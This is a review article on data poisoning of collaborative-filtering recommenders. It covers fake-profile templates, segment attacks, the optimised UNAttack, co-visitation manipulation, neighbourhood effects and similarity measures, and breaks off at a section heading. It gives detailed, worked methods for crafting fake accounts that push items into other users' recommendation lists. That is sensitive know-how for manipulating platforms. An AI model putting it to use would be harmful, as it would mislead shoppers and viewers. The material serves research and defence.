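# How data poisoning works against neighbourhood, association-rule, graph and latent-factor recommenders

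## What collaborative filtering is and what a poisoning attack does to it

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on the recorded behaviour of many other people. Online shops, video sites and app stores use it to choose what to show each visitor. The method needs no description of the items. It recommends a film to someone because people with related records watched it or rated it highly. Anyone who can open an account, or on some sites merely visit a page, can therefore add to the data used to make everyone else's recommendations. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds false records so that the recommender, while working as designed, shows other people what the attacker wants them to see.

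Researchers have studied the problem for more than twenty years under several names. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, called the false users shills, and other early papers used the term profile injection. More recent work, such as the survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, treats it as a case of data poisoning, the injection of crafted data into a model's training process. The motive is commercial more often than not. Lam and Riedl recalled that in June 2001 Sony Pictures admitted to promoting new films with quotations from nonexistent critics.

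*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes poisoning from profile pollution, in which an attacker alters a person's history by forging requests from their browser. A poisoner leaves the history of the person they want to influence alone and changes only the other data the recommender uses.

### Records and lists

Collaborative filtering usually starts with a user–item matrix, which has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a record in each cell of what that user did with that item. Explicit data are ratings, typically one to five stars. Implicit data are records of behaviour such as views, clicks and purchases, and the cell holds a 1 if the system recorded the event and a 0 if it did not. A 0 does not mean that the user disliked the item. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues,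 2005) gives the example of visitors who spend less time on web page A than on page B. They may prefer B, but this does not show that they disliked A. The distinction also limits attackers, who can give a rival's product one star in explicit data but have no equivalent negative action in implicit data. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only implicit data because most real services run on it.

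Nearly all the cells are empty. MovieLens 100K, a film-rating data set used throughout this literature, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so about 94% of the matrix is blank. In the Amazon Instant Video data that Fang and colleagues also used, 5,073 users gave 48,843 ratings to 10,843 items, an average of fewer than ten ratings per user, and 99.9% of the cells are blank. The recommender scores each blank cell in a person's row, sorts the items by score and shows the N highest, called the top-N list. Many sites also attach a list to an item, under a heading such as "people who viewed this also viewed".

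A film's place in the recommendation list matters more than its predicted rating. Lam and Riedl examined 137,991 searches for recommendations on the MovieLens site and found that the median search ended within the first 40 titles. An attack that raises a film's predicted rating from two stars to three may therefore change nothing users see, while a much smaller increase for a film just below the cutoff puts it on the list they view.

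### Four families of recommender

Fang and colleagues sort collaborative filtering roughly into four families, according to how each one extracts a score from the matrix.

A neighbourhood method looks for similar rows or columns of the ratings matrix. The user-based version finds the people whose ratings most resemble yours and predicts your rating of a film from theirs. The item-based version finds the films whose ratings, across all users, most resemble those of the films you already rated.

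An association-rule method counts how often two items occur together. If many people who rated A highly also rated B highly, the system recommends B to the next person who likes A. On sites that record visits instead of ratings, the method counts co-visitations, which are pairs of items that the same visitor viewed, usually in one session. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), cite publications by Google and Amazon that describe recommenders of this kind for YouTube and Amazon's shop. Such a system may count visitors who have no account.

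A graph method treats the matrix as a network in which users and items are points and each rating is a line between a user and an item, weighted by the rating. To make recommendations for a user, it starts a random walk at that user, occasionally returns the walk to the start, and ranks items by how often the walk visits them. Fang and colleagues name eBay and Huawei's app store as companies that deployed graph methods.

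A latent-factor method, of which matrix factorisation is the standard example, assumes that a small number of hidden factors can account for most of the matrix. It learns a vector, which is a short list of numbers, for every user and every item, and scores a user-item pair by multiplying their vectors together. The factors have no preset meanings. Netflix used matrix factorisation to recommend films.

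The four families overlap. When the data are implicit, an item-based neighbourhood method can perform the same calculation that Yang and Gong attribute to Amazon's co-visitation system, which counts the visitors two items share and adjusts for the popularity of both. Graph neural networks combine a network of users and items with learned vectors. Poisoning research also covers other kinds of recommender. Huang, Mu and colleagues extended it to deep-learning recommenders in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), and *AlignPoison* (2026) extends it to generative ones, which produce the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The four older families are still the place to start, because in each of them one can trace the effect of a false record by hand.

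### Promotion and demotion

The item the attacker cares about is called the target item. Yang and Gong define a promotion attack as one that makes the recommender show the target to as many users as possible, and a demotion attack as one that makes it show the target to as few as possible. Older papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks. An attacker may also aim at one group of users, such as the women on a site, or want to ruin the recommendations so that people stop trusting them.

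Where users give star ratings, the obvious way to demote an item is to have fake users give it the lowest rating. But the attacker cannot delete the genuine records that put the target on people's lists, and implicit data has no low rating to give. The attacker can get round both obstacles by promoting other items. A top-N list has a fixed number of places, so an item drops off once enough others overtake it. Yang and Gong base their demotion attack on this. If the target is eighth in a list of ten, the attacker lifts the items in ninth, tenth and eleventh place above it, and the target drops to eleventh, off the list. A target in first place requires ten such lifts. Fang and colleagues therefore treat demotion as a special case of promotion and study only promotion, as does much of the later work.

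Burke and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to promote her own book while demoting others in the same genre. These goals are hard to combine. If her fake users give the competing books low ratings, they stop resembling the readers she hopes to reach, who enjoy the genre.

### The parts of a fake user

A fake user is an account that the attacker controls, together with its ratings or clicks. It adds one row to the matrix. Fang and colleagues break this row into the rating for the target item (the maximum, in a promotion attack), the other items the account rates, called filler items, and the ratings it gives those fillers. The remaining cells are blank.

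The target rating pushes predictions for the attacker's chosen item up or down, and the filler ratings determine which users are affected. In an example from Burke and colleagues, an author named Eve wants to sell her book, and a reader named Alice has rated four other books 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The genuine user most similar to Alice gave those four books nearly the same ratings and gave Eve's book 0.0, so a recommender that relies on the single most similar user predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then adds an account that copies Alice's four ratings and gives Eve's book 1.0. This account becomes the most similar user, and the prediction changes from 0.0 to 1.0. If the account had rated only Eve's book, it would have had no rated books in common with Alice and no influence on her prediction.

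Some papers divide the fillers into "selected" items, which the attacker picks for some property, and "filler" items, which the attacker picks at random. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) does this, following a 2007 paper by Mobasher and colleagues, as does *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025). Fang and colleagues use "filler" for both, which makes it easier to compare recommender families, since what counts as a well-chosen filler differs from one family to the next.

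### Attack size and hit ratio

Attack size is the number of fake users as a percentage of the genuine ones. At 1%, that is nine accounts on MovieLens 100K and about fifty on Amazon Instant Video. Some papers measure it differently. *AlignPoison* divides the poisoned data by the whole data set after poisoning, which makes little difference when the numbers are small. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* sets the number of fake users at 10 to 20% of the number of ratings the target item already has. For an item with 50 ratings, 10% means five fake users, regardless of how many users the site has.

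Attack size also doesn't measure how many ratings each fake user adds. Lam and Riedl added at most 100 fake users to 7,463 genuine ones, an attack size of 1.3%. Each fake user rated all 3,404 films, so 100 of them added about 340,000 ratings to a data set with a million genuine ones. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, a fake user normally rates only ten filler items and the target. A 1% attack in 2004 was therefore very different from a 1% attack in 2018, and most later papers limit the number of ratings per fake user as well as the number of fake users.

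The hit ratio measures an attack's success as the share of genuine users whose top-N list contains the target item. Papers write it as HR@10 when the list has ten places. They often report gains as multiples, which can mislead when the starting value is close to zero. Fang and colleagues report that a simple 1% attack on the Amazon data multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular items by roughly 300, from 0.01% of users to about 3%.

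In terms of these two measures, the attacker's general problem is to choose the fake users' rows so that the target's hit ratio is as high as possible after the recommender has learned from the genuine and fake rows together. The number of fake users and the items each may rate are limited. Fang and colleagues note that this formulation fits any recommender but that solving it exactly is infeasible. There are too many candidate attacks to try them all. Xie and colleagues put their number on the order of the number of items raised to the power of the total number of ratings the fake users give, which is about 10 to the power of 290 for nine fake users with ten items each on MovieLens 100K. Every practical attack therefore takes a shortcut, and the shortcuts that exploit how one family of recommenders works are described with that family.

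### What the attacker knows

Fang and colleagues define three settings by what the attacker knows about the algorithm. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, for example that the site uses a random walk but not how often the walk returns to its start. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know which algorithm the site uses. In all three settings, the attacker has all or a good part of the genuine ratings, which is plausible where a site publishes its users' reviews.

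Other papers use the same labels differently. Xie and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has all the genuine data but knows nothing about the model, which Fang and colleagues would call black-box. *IndirectAD* (2025) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the complete data. Yang and Gong instead grade the attacker's knowledge as high, medium or low, based mainly on data. A high-knowledge attacker has the co-visitation counts behind the recommendation lists and knows the popularity below which the site won't recommend an item. A medium-knowledge attacker has the public lists and each item's view count, and a low-knowledge attacker has only the lists. A "black-box" result obtained with every genuine rating is weak evidence about a site that hides its ratings, so it is clearer to describe the attacker's access to data separately from their knowledge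 of the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) does this, giving access to data as a share of the training data.

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes two options for an attacker who does not know the algorithm. The attacker can query the live recommender and observe its output, or train a surrogate model, which is their own stand-in for the hidden recommender, and design the fake users against that. The surrogate is useful only to the extent that the attack transfers, meaning that it also affects a recommender it was not designed for.

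### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

The oldest attacks are templates for filling in a fake user's row of ratings. They do not depend on the recommender's algorithm, so they need no surrogate model. Every template gives a promoted target the maximum rating, and the templates differ only in how they fill the rest of the row.

In a random attack, the attacker draws each filler rating from the overall distribution of ratings on the site. Lam and Riedl, who called this RandomBot, used a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1, matching their data set. In an average attack (their AverageBot), the attacker draws each filler rating from a curve centred on that item's own mean, so a film that most people find mediocre gets mediocre ratings from the fake users too. This requires knowing each item's mean rating, but many sites display it beside the item.

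A bandwagon attack includes a few best-sellers among its fillers. Many people have rated these items, so a fake user who has rated them overlaps with almost anyone. Burke and colleagues observed that the ratings of these items need not be high, since most users will have some opinion of them. Fang and colleagues tested a variant in which a tenth of the fillers come from items with high average ratings and the rest are random. Many people have not necessarily rated an item with a high average, so this variant may understate how effective a bandwagon attack can be.

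When the data are implicit, the random and average attacks become identical, and only the bandwagon attack remains distinct. The random and average attacks both pick their items at random, and there are no filler ratings to distinguish them.

Fang and colleagues ran the templates against a graph recommender with ten fillers per fake user, and averaged the HR@10 over ten randomly chosen target items:

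| Attack | MovieLens, 1% | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon video, 1% | Amazon video, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Random | 0.0030 | 0.0052 | 0.0377 | 0.2692 |
| Average | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0397 | 0.2775 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0030 | 0.0048 | 0.0372 | 0.2660 |

The results here depend far more on the data set than on the template, which makes little difference. At an attack size of 5%, the same crude attack reaches one user in two hundred on MovieLens and more than one in four on the Amazon data. For unpopular targets on MovieLens, all three templates scored zero at every attack size up to 5%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the sparser Amazon matrix is easier to attack because a fake user can more easily resemble many genuine users when those users have rated few items, though two data sets are too few to tell.

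In 2004, Lam and Riedl found a clear difference between templates on a user-based neighbourhood method. With 25 fake users, the random attack raised the number of target films in people's top-40 lists by 711%, and the average attack raised it by 1,286%. A plausible reason is that the average attack's realistic filler ratings make fake users more similar to genuine ones, which gives them more influence when the recommender ranks people by similarity. A random walk does not compare users this way. So even an attack designed without regard to the algorithm can affect some algorithms more than others.

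The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) traces the later shift in leading research from these templates to optimised attacks. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* describes the performance of the early hand-made attacks as limited, but they are still the baseline that a new attack has to beat.

### A small data set

An example with five users and five items is enough to trace a false record through each family of recommenders. The data are implicit, so a 1 means the user chose the item.

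| | A | B | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each fake user | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker wants the system to recommend item T to user 1, who has chosen A and B. Without interference, the natural recommendation is C, because user 2 chose A, B and C, and user 3 chose B and C. The only genuine buyer of T is user 5, who has no items in common with user 1. User 5 is connected to user 1 only indirectly, by sharing D with user 4, who shares C with users 2 and 3.

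Each fake user chooses A, B and T. T is the target, and A and B are fillers, picked because user 1 has also chosen them. A single fake user is an attack size of 20%, far larger than any in the experiments, so the example can show how an attack works but not how large it needs to be. If T takes the top place in user 1's list and nobody else's list changes, the hit ratio for lists of one item rises by 0.2.

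The attack doesn't change User 1's own row, and the false row is the same whichever recommender receives it. The recommenders differ in the arithmetic they use to turn these rows into recommendations, so we need to ask which quantity lets a false record affect another person's list.

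## Neighbourhood methods: fake users who become neighbours

In a user-based neighbourhood method, that quantity is the similarity between two users' rows. The recommender compares a user u with every other user and keeps the K most similar, u's nearest neighbours. To score an item i for u, it takes those of the K neighbours who rated i, multiplies each one's rating by their similarity to u, and adds up the results:

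score(u, i) = Σ similarity(u, v) × rating(v, i)

Only the K nearest neighbours affect u's recommendations, so a fake user must be one of them for its ratings to have any effect. It must then help give the target a larger total than the genuine neighbours give their own favourites.

### Competition for neighbour places

The small data set shows both hurdles. Take cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two rows. With ones and zeros, it is the number of items two users share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of items they chose. User 1 chose two items, user 2 chose three, and they share two, so their similarity is 2/√6, or 0.816. With K = 3, user 1's recommendations change as follows:

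| | User 1's neighbours, with similarity | Score of C | Score of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | User 2 (0.816), user 3 (0.5), user 4 or 5 (0) | 1.316 | 0 |
| One fake user | User 2 (0.816), fake user (0.816), user 3 (0.5) | 1.316 | 0.816 |
| Two fake users | User 2 (0.816), two fake users (0.816 each) | 0.816 | 1.633 |

The first fake user easily displaces the third neighbour, who had nothing in common with user 1. But T still scores lower than C, which users 2 and 3 support. The second fake user doubles T's score and pushes user 3 out of the neighbourhood, removing that user's support for C. With K = 4, user 3 would have stayed and T would have beaten C by 0.32 instead of 0.82.

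The same fake users affect other people differently. A single one puts T at the top of user 2's list. It displaces user 4, the only neighbour who had recommended anything new to user 2, which leaves T as the only new item to recommend. The fake users cannot become neighbours of user 3, because their similarity to user 3 is 0.408 and the third-nearest genuine user's is 0.5. Adding more copies of the same row would not change that.

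### Item-based neighbourhoods

An item-based method compares columns instead of rows. For implicit data, it can score an item by adding up its similarities to the items the user has already chosen. With cosine similarity, C starts with a score of 1.075 for user 1 and T starts with 0. One fake user changes these scores to 0.911 and 0.762, and two change them to 0.805 and 1.094, so T again ranks above C. C's score falls even though no user has dropped it, because each fake user chooses A and B but not C, which makes the columns for A and B less similar to C's.

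Here the fake users do not compete with genuine users for a place. They have to change the similarity between T and items that user 1 already likes, and every genuine user who chose one of those items without T counts against them. Suppose 25 fake users choose both T and an item with 10,000 genuine buyers, and nobody else has bought T. The similarity between the two items is then only 0.05. If the other item has 100 genuine buyers, it is 0.45. A best-seller helps a fake user resemble many people, but it is a poor partner for the target when the recommender compares items. (Association-rule methods, the subject of the next section, count shared visits or purchases in a closely related way.)

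Star ratings add another obstacle. The usual item-based prediction is an average of the user's own ratings of similar items, weighted by similarity. Fake users can change the weights but not the ratings, so the target's predicted rating cannot exceed the highest rating the user gave any of those items.

### User-based against item-based methods

Lam and Riedl compared the two methods under the random and average attacks, with K = 20 for both. They used 22 target films with between zero and 2,654 ratings, and each fake user promoted or demoted all 22 at once. Before the attack, the average user's top 40 contained 0.57 of these films under the user-based method and 0.24 under the item-based one. With 100 fake users, the number changed by these percentages:

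| Attack | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, random | +1,649% | +229% |
| Promotion, average | +1,918% | +117% |
| Demotion, random | −32% | +333% |
| Demotion, average | −75% | −71% |

Under the user-based method, the average attack filled roughly 11 of the 40 places in the recommendation list with target films. Under the item-based method, every promotion attack placed fewer than one target film per list on average. The average attack raised predicted ratings by 1.30 stars in the user-based method and 0.47 in the item-based one. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-based methods.

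Lam and Riedl's demotion results support this advice much less. The average attack removed about the same proportion of target films from both methods' lists. The random demotion attack backfired on the item-based method, which recommended the films more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl could not explain this, though they had seen small examples in which promoting an item to some users demoted it for others.

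The user-based method was weak partly because the version Lam and Riedl used chose neighbours separately for each film, from among the people who had rated it. Fake users promoting an obscure film therefore competed for places only with its few genuine raters, and Lam and Riedl found that less popular films were easier to push into people's lists. The recommender also reduced the similarity of users with fewer than 50 ratings in common, so they had each fake user rate the entire catalogue. A reviewer suggested that 20 neighbours were too few and that fake users could displace genuine ones too easily. When Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours, the results barely changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall.

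### The segment attack

Random and average attacks are a weak test of an item-based method because they don't associate the target with particular items. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) confirmed on MovieLens 100K that the average attack shifts item-based predictions less than user-based ones, then designed an attack for the item-based method.

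The segment attack grew out of an attack on a single person, in which fake users give top ratings to that person's favourite items and to the target item. This works against both user-based and item-based methods, but the attacker has to know each person's favourites and build a new attack for every person. The segment attack instead targets a group of people who share a known taste. The attacker needs only a short list of items that the group likes, which is often public knowledge. For example, the author of a children's fantasy book could have fake users give top ratings to both her book and the Harry Potter series.

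For their main experiment, Mobasher and colleagues chose five well-known horror films (Alien, Psycho, The Shining, Jaws and The Birds) and defined the segment as people who had given four or five stars to at least three of them. Each fake user gave five stars to all five films and to the target. The attack worked best when the fake users gave all other films one star.

The low ratings help because the method compares films by adjusted cosine similarity, which subtracts each user's average rating before comparing two films' ratings. Suppose a fake user gives five stars to the five horror films and the target, and one star to fifty other films. Its average is 1.43, so its ratings for the target and each horror film are 3.57 above average. For each horror film, this adds 3.57 × 3.57, or about 12.8, to the numerator of its similarity with the target. A genuine fan who averages 3.6 stars and gives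 both films five adds only 1.96. The one-star ratings also lower the target's similarity to films outside the genre.

Mobasher and colleagues averaged their results over 50 target films. They published most of the results as charts, so only approximate values are available. Against the item-based method, the average and bandwagon attacks stayed below a hit ratio of about 0.03, even for lists of 50 films. The segment attack, with 1% fake users, is plotted on a scale that runs to 0.6. It affected users in general to some extent, but affected the horror fans far more. Its effect also grew as the segment narrowed from people who liked one of the five films to people who liked two and then three. A second segment, built on Harrison Ford's films, confirmed the result.

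An attacker who wants to reach every user gains less from this, but sellers usually care most about the people likely to buy. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) described both user-based and item-based methods as highly vulnerable to specific attacks. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) also found, through theoretical and empirical analysis, that common nearest-neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation.

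Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating accuracy and robustness impacts of power user attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, also attacked the item-based method, but used "power items" instead of a genre. He picked these in several ways, one of which was to count how many other items' neighbourhoods each item appears in. His fake users rated the power items close to each item's genuine average and gave top ratings to a set of targets at once. On MovieLens 100K, he used 10 or 50 fake users and 10 or 50 targets.

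Seminario found that promoting many targets together affected item-based recommendations more than promoting one, and that the attack could work for established items as well as new ones. However, he counted a hit whenever a user's list of 40 recommendations contained at least one target. This is much more likely with 50 targets than with one, so his hit ratios can't be compared with those for a single item.

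### UNAttack: computing the fake users

All these attacks choose their fillers by a rule, whereas optimised attacks compute them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes some optimised attacks that treat the choice of fake users as a two-level problem, in which the attacker looks for the best fake rows and the recommender has to learn from each candidate set. A user-based neighbourhood method makes this easier because it computes scores directly from the rows, with no training stage. An attacker who has the ratings and knows the method can therefore calculate how a small change to a fake row would affect each score.

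Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, used this property in an attack they called UNAttack. They could not optimise the hit ratio directly, since it stays the same under most small changes and then jumps when the target enters someone's list. They replaced it with a loss, a smooth quantity that falls as the attack improves. For each genuine user u who has not rated the target t, and a fake user f, the loss has two parts:

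neighbour loss = Σ σ(similarity(u, v) − similarity(u, f)), over u's K nearest neighbours v

ranking loss = Σ σ(score(u, i) − score(u, t)), over the items i in u's top-N list

total loss = (1 − λ) × neighbour loss + λ × ranking loss

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The two losses correspond to the two hurdles in the small example. The neighbour loss falls as the fake user becomes more similar to u than the existing neighbours are, and the ranking loss falls as the target overtakes the items in u's list. UNAttack weights the two losses using λ, a number between 0 and 1, and sums the result over all users who have not rated the target.

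The neighbour loss only loosely measures whether a fake user enters a real user's neighbourhood. Cosine similarities between rows of ratings lie between 0 and 1, so their differences lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of σ varies only from about 0.20 to 0.25. The attack therefore gains nearly as much from increasing a fake user's similarity to someone whose neighbourhood it cannot enter as from overtaking the last neighbour of someone whose neighbourhood it has almost entered. As a result, this part of the loss mostly rewards similarity to users in general.

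Chen and colleagues report that the neighbour loss matters more than the ranking loss. But when they describe the extreme values of λ, they swap the two losses compared with their equation, so it is unclear which one their experiment favoured.

Ratings are whole numbers, so they can't be improved in small steps. While it searches, UNAttack therefore lets them take any value from 0, meaning blank, to the maximum. Each step moves the fake user's row in the direction that reduces the loss, then resets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Cosine similarity to u rises with the fake user's ratings on items that u rated and falls as the norm of the whole row grows.

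When the search ends, UNAttack keeps the z items with the highest values as fillers and discards the values. It then rates the fillers as an average attack would and gives the target item the maximum rating. The attack generates fake users one at a time and adds each to the data before computing the next, so that later ones can build on the effects of earlier ones. Generating enough fake users for a 2% attack took 9 to 28 minutes on a single machine, depending on the data set.

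### Results on three data sets

Chen and colleagues tested UNAttack against a user-based recommender with K = 30, recommendation lists of 20 items and cosine similarity. Each fake user rated as many fillers as the average genuine user rated items. The table gives the hit ratio averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. "Co-rated" is a version of Yang and Gong's attack that favours fillers people often rate together with the target.

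| | FilmTrust | MovieLens 100K | Amazon video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 1,508 | 943 | 2,378 |
| Ratings per user | 23 | 106 | 10 |
| No attack | 0.0058 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |
| Average, 2% | 0.0106 | 0.0057 | 0.0485 |
| Co-rated, 2% | 0.0314 | 0.0469 | 0.1035 |
| UNAttack, 0.5% | 0.0578 | 0.0093 | 0.0912 |
| UNAttack, 1% | 0.0881 | 0.0202 | 0.1304 |
| UNAttack, 2% | 0.1274 | 0.0911 | 0.1794 |

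On MovieLens, the average, random and bandwagon attacks had no measurable effect, most likely because their fake users hardly ever got into anyone's neighbourhood. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, on different MovieLens data, the average attack had greatly changed the recommendation lists. There, each fake user had rated the whole catalogue and competed for a place in the neighbourhood only with people who had rated the target. The same attack can therefore work against one user-based recommender and fail against another.

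The choice of fillers matters, since UNAttack beat the average attack in every column with a quarter as many fake users. The effect of adding fake users also differs between data sets. Doubling them from 1% to 2% multiplied UNAttack's hit ratio by 4.5 on MovieLens but raised it by less than 40% on the Amazon data. The small example suggests that this difference comes from density. Several fake users may have to enter the same neighbourhood in a dense data set before the target outscores the items that the genuine neighbours agree on. One or two may be enough in a sparse data set, because the neighbours agree on little.

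Chen and colleagues stress that UNAttack works best for items with fewer than five ratings. With 1% fake users on FilmTrust, it multiplied the hit ratio of these items by 827, compared with 15 for random targets and 1.2 for items that were already doing well. But all three groups gained about eight percentage points. The hit ratio rose from 0.0001 to 0.0827 for the items with few ratings, from 0.0058 to 0.0881 for the random ones and from 0.3997 to 0.4804 for the successful ones. On the Amazon data, all three gained about 12 points. So on these two data sets, the attack reached about as many extra people whatever the target's starting hit ratio. On MovieLens, however, with 2% fake users, the successful items gained 17 points and those with few ratings gained 7.

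### Neighbourhood size and profile length

Chen and colleagues varied K from 1 to 50 with 2% fake users. On FilmTrust and the Amazon data, a larger K made the attack more effective because it included fake users who had ranked just outside the neighbourhood. If a fake user is someone's 25th-nearest neighbour, a recommender with K = 20 ignores it and one with K = 30 counts it. On MovieLens, the hit ratio fell once K passed 30. They suggest that the additional genuine neighbours push fake users out, but raising K cannot remove anyone who was already among the nearest. A better explanation is that the extra genuine neighbours add their ratings to items that compete with the target, and whether this outweighs the effect of including more fake users depends on the data.

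The number of fillers involves a similar trade-off. If the fake user in the small example also chose D, which user 1 has not chosen, its similarity to user 1 would drop from 0.816 to 0.707. For long rows of ones and zeros, adding a filler raises the expected cosine similarity to u only if the probability that u has chosen it is more than about half the proportion of the fake user's existing items that u has also chosen. If u has chosen a tenth of those items, the probability must be more than about one in twenty. Popular items easily meet this threshold, but an attacker who keeps adding fillers eventually runs out of popular items.

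This fits the experiments. On FilmTrust and the Amazon data, UNAttack worked best when the fake users had about as many ratings as the average genuine user, and giving them more ratings weakened the attack. On the denser MovieLens data, its performance was steady above 50 filler items.

### Does Euclidean similarity protect a recommender?

The most useful finding for an operator would be Chen and colleagues' claim, in their abstract, that neighbourhood recommenders using Euclidean similarity have strong robustness. They compared three similarity measures with 2% fake users and random targets. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two users' rows of ratings, Pearson similarity does much the same after subtracting each user's average rating, and Euclidean similarity depends on the straight-line distance between the rows. Every attack was less effective against the Euclidean version.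 They explain that a fake user's row can point in the same direction as a genuine user's while remaining far away from it.

The small data set shows that using Euclidean distance alone doesn't prevent the attack. With blanks counted as zeros, the squared distance between two rows is the number of cells in which they differ. User 2 and each fake user are at distance 1 from user 1, user 3 is at √2, and users 4 and 5 are at 2. If we convert each distance d to a similarity with the common formula 1/(1 + d), then with K = 3 and two fake users, T scores 1.0 and C scores 0.5, so the attack succeeds as it did with cosine.

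Under Euclidean distance, a different kind of fake user works. Each filler that u also chose reduces the fake user's squared distance from u, and each filler that u did not choose increases it by the same amount. A filler therefore helps on average only if more than half of the users have chosen it, and few items in a sparse catalogue are that popular. The fake users in these experiments have 10, 23 or 106 fillers, many of which increase their distance from real users. A fake user with a nearly empty row is fairly close to everyone. One who chose only T would be at distance √3 from user 1 and would become the third neighbour, ahead of users 4 and 5, despite having no item in common with user 1. Under cosine similarity, the same account's similarity to user 1 would be zero.

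Chen and colleagues design their attack for cosine similarity and do not report redesigning the fake users for the Euclidean recommender. Their experiment shows that fake users of average length do badly against that recommender, but it doesn't test an attack made for Euclidean distance. The arithmetic above suggests that such an attack would look quite different. Chen and colleagues also give no figures for recommendation accuracy under each measure, which an operator would need before switching.

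Research on hubs gives another reason to doubt that Euclidean distance alone would keep a fake user from becoming everyone's neighbour. Nanopoulos, Radovanović and Ivanović (2009), in *How does high dimensionality affect collaborative filtering?*, describe how hubs form in data with very many dimensions, such as ratings of thousands of items. A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of many others, so a fake user who becomes one can reach a large part of the site at once. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Hubness*, named hubs as a cause of vulnerability in recommender systems, and *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a defence against attacks that exploit them. Hubs form under Euclidean distance too. Hara and colleagues, in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*,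 found that centring the data does nothing against them there, because it shifts every point by the same amount and so leaves the distances between points unchanged. Their experiments concerned classification, not recommendation.

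## Association-rule methods: false co-occurrence between items

An association-rule method's recommendations depend only on how often items occur together, so the attacker targets pairs of items. A fake user's record doesn't need to resemble anyone else's, because the method has no neighbourhoods for the fake user to enter.

### Support and confidence

The technique comes from the analysis of shopping baskets. A rule has the form {A, B} → C, meaning that people who chose A and B tend to choose C. Two numbers describe it:

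support = users with A, B and C / all users

confidence = users with A, B and C / users with A and B

In the small data set, users 1 and 2 chose both A and B, and user 2 also chose C. The rule {A, B} → C therefore has a support of 20% and a confidence of 50%, and there is no rule {A, B} → T. One fake user who chooses A, B and T creates that rule with a confidence of 33% and lowers C's confidence to 33%. A second such user raises T's confidence to 50% and lowers C's to 25%.

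Real systems discard rules whose support is below a set minimum, since a pattern found in two or three people is probably a coincidence. The standard algorithm, Apriori, first keeps the single items that meet the minimum, then the pairs of those items that also meet it, then the triples, and so on. It can skip all other combinations because a set of items never occurs more often than any of its parts.

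The minimum support threshold also stops small attacks. If a site has 1,000 users, none of whom has chosen both A and T, and the threshold is 5%, an attacker needs 53 fake users who choose both before any rule can link the two items, however high the rule's confidence.

### Co-visitation scores

Lists headed "people who viewed this also viewed" rely on a simpler method that looks only at pairs, which Fang and colleagues class with the association-rule recommenders. Let w(i) be the number of visits to item i, its popularity, and w(i, j) the number of co-visitations, or co-visits, of i and j. The score of the pair is

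score(i, j) = w(i, j) / f(w(i), w(j))

The function f corrects for popularity, since a best-seller co-occurs with almost everything. According to Yang and Gong, citing publications from 2010 and 2003, YouTube used the product w(i) × w(j) and Amazon used the square root of that product. When someone opens item i's page, the site ranks the other items by their score with i and shows the top N.

Every item on i's list has the same w(i) in its score, so under the product form the ranking depends only on w(i, j)/w(j). This is the share of j's visits that came with a visit to i or, in association-rule terms, the confidence of j → i. An obscure item can easily have a high share, so YouTube left out items whose popularity was below a threshold, τ.

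In the small data set, one fake user who views A, B and T changes the list on A's page as follows:

| Item on A's list | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| T | 0 | 0.167 |

T overtakes C. The fake user's visit to B does not affect their order, so a visitor who viewed only A and T would also have moved T above C. The site would then show T to everyone who opened A's page, whatever else they had viewed.

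Personal recommendations can build on the same lists. YouTube's published system merged the lists of all the videos a person had watched into a pool of candidates, widened the pool with the candidates' own lists, and recommended the best videos in it. If a site simply added the scores from A's and B's lists for user 1, T would reach 0.292 and C 0.278, so a single fake user would be enough to put T ahead. With Amazon's square root in place of the product, the same fake user leaves C ahead, as in the item-based calculation in the previous section.

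### The cost of one anchor item

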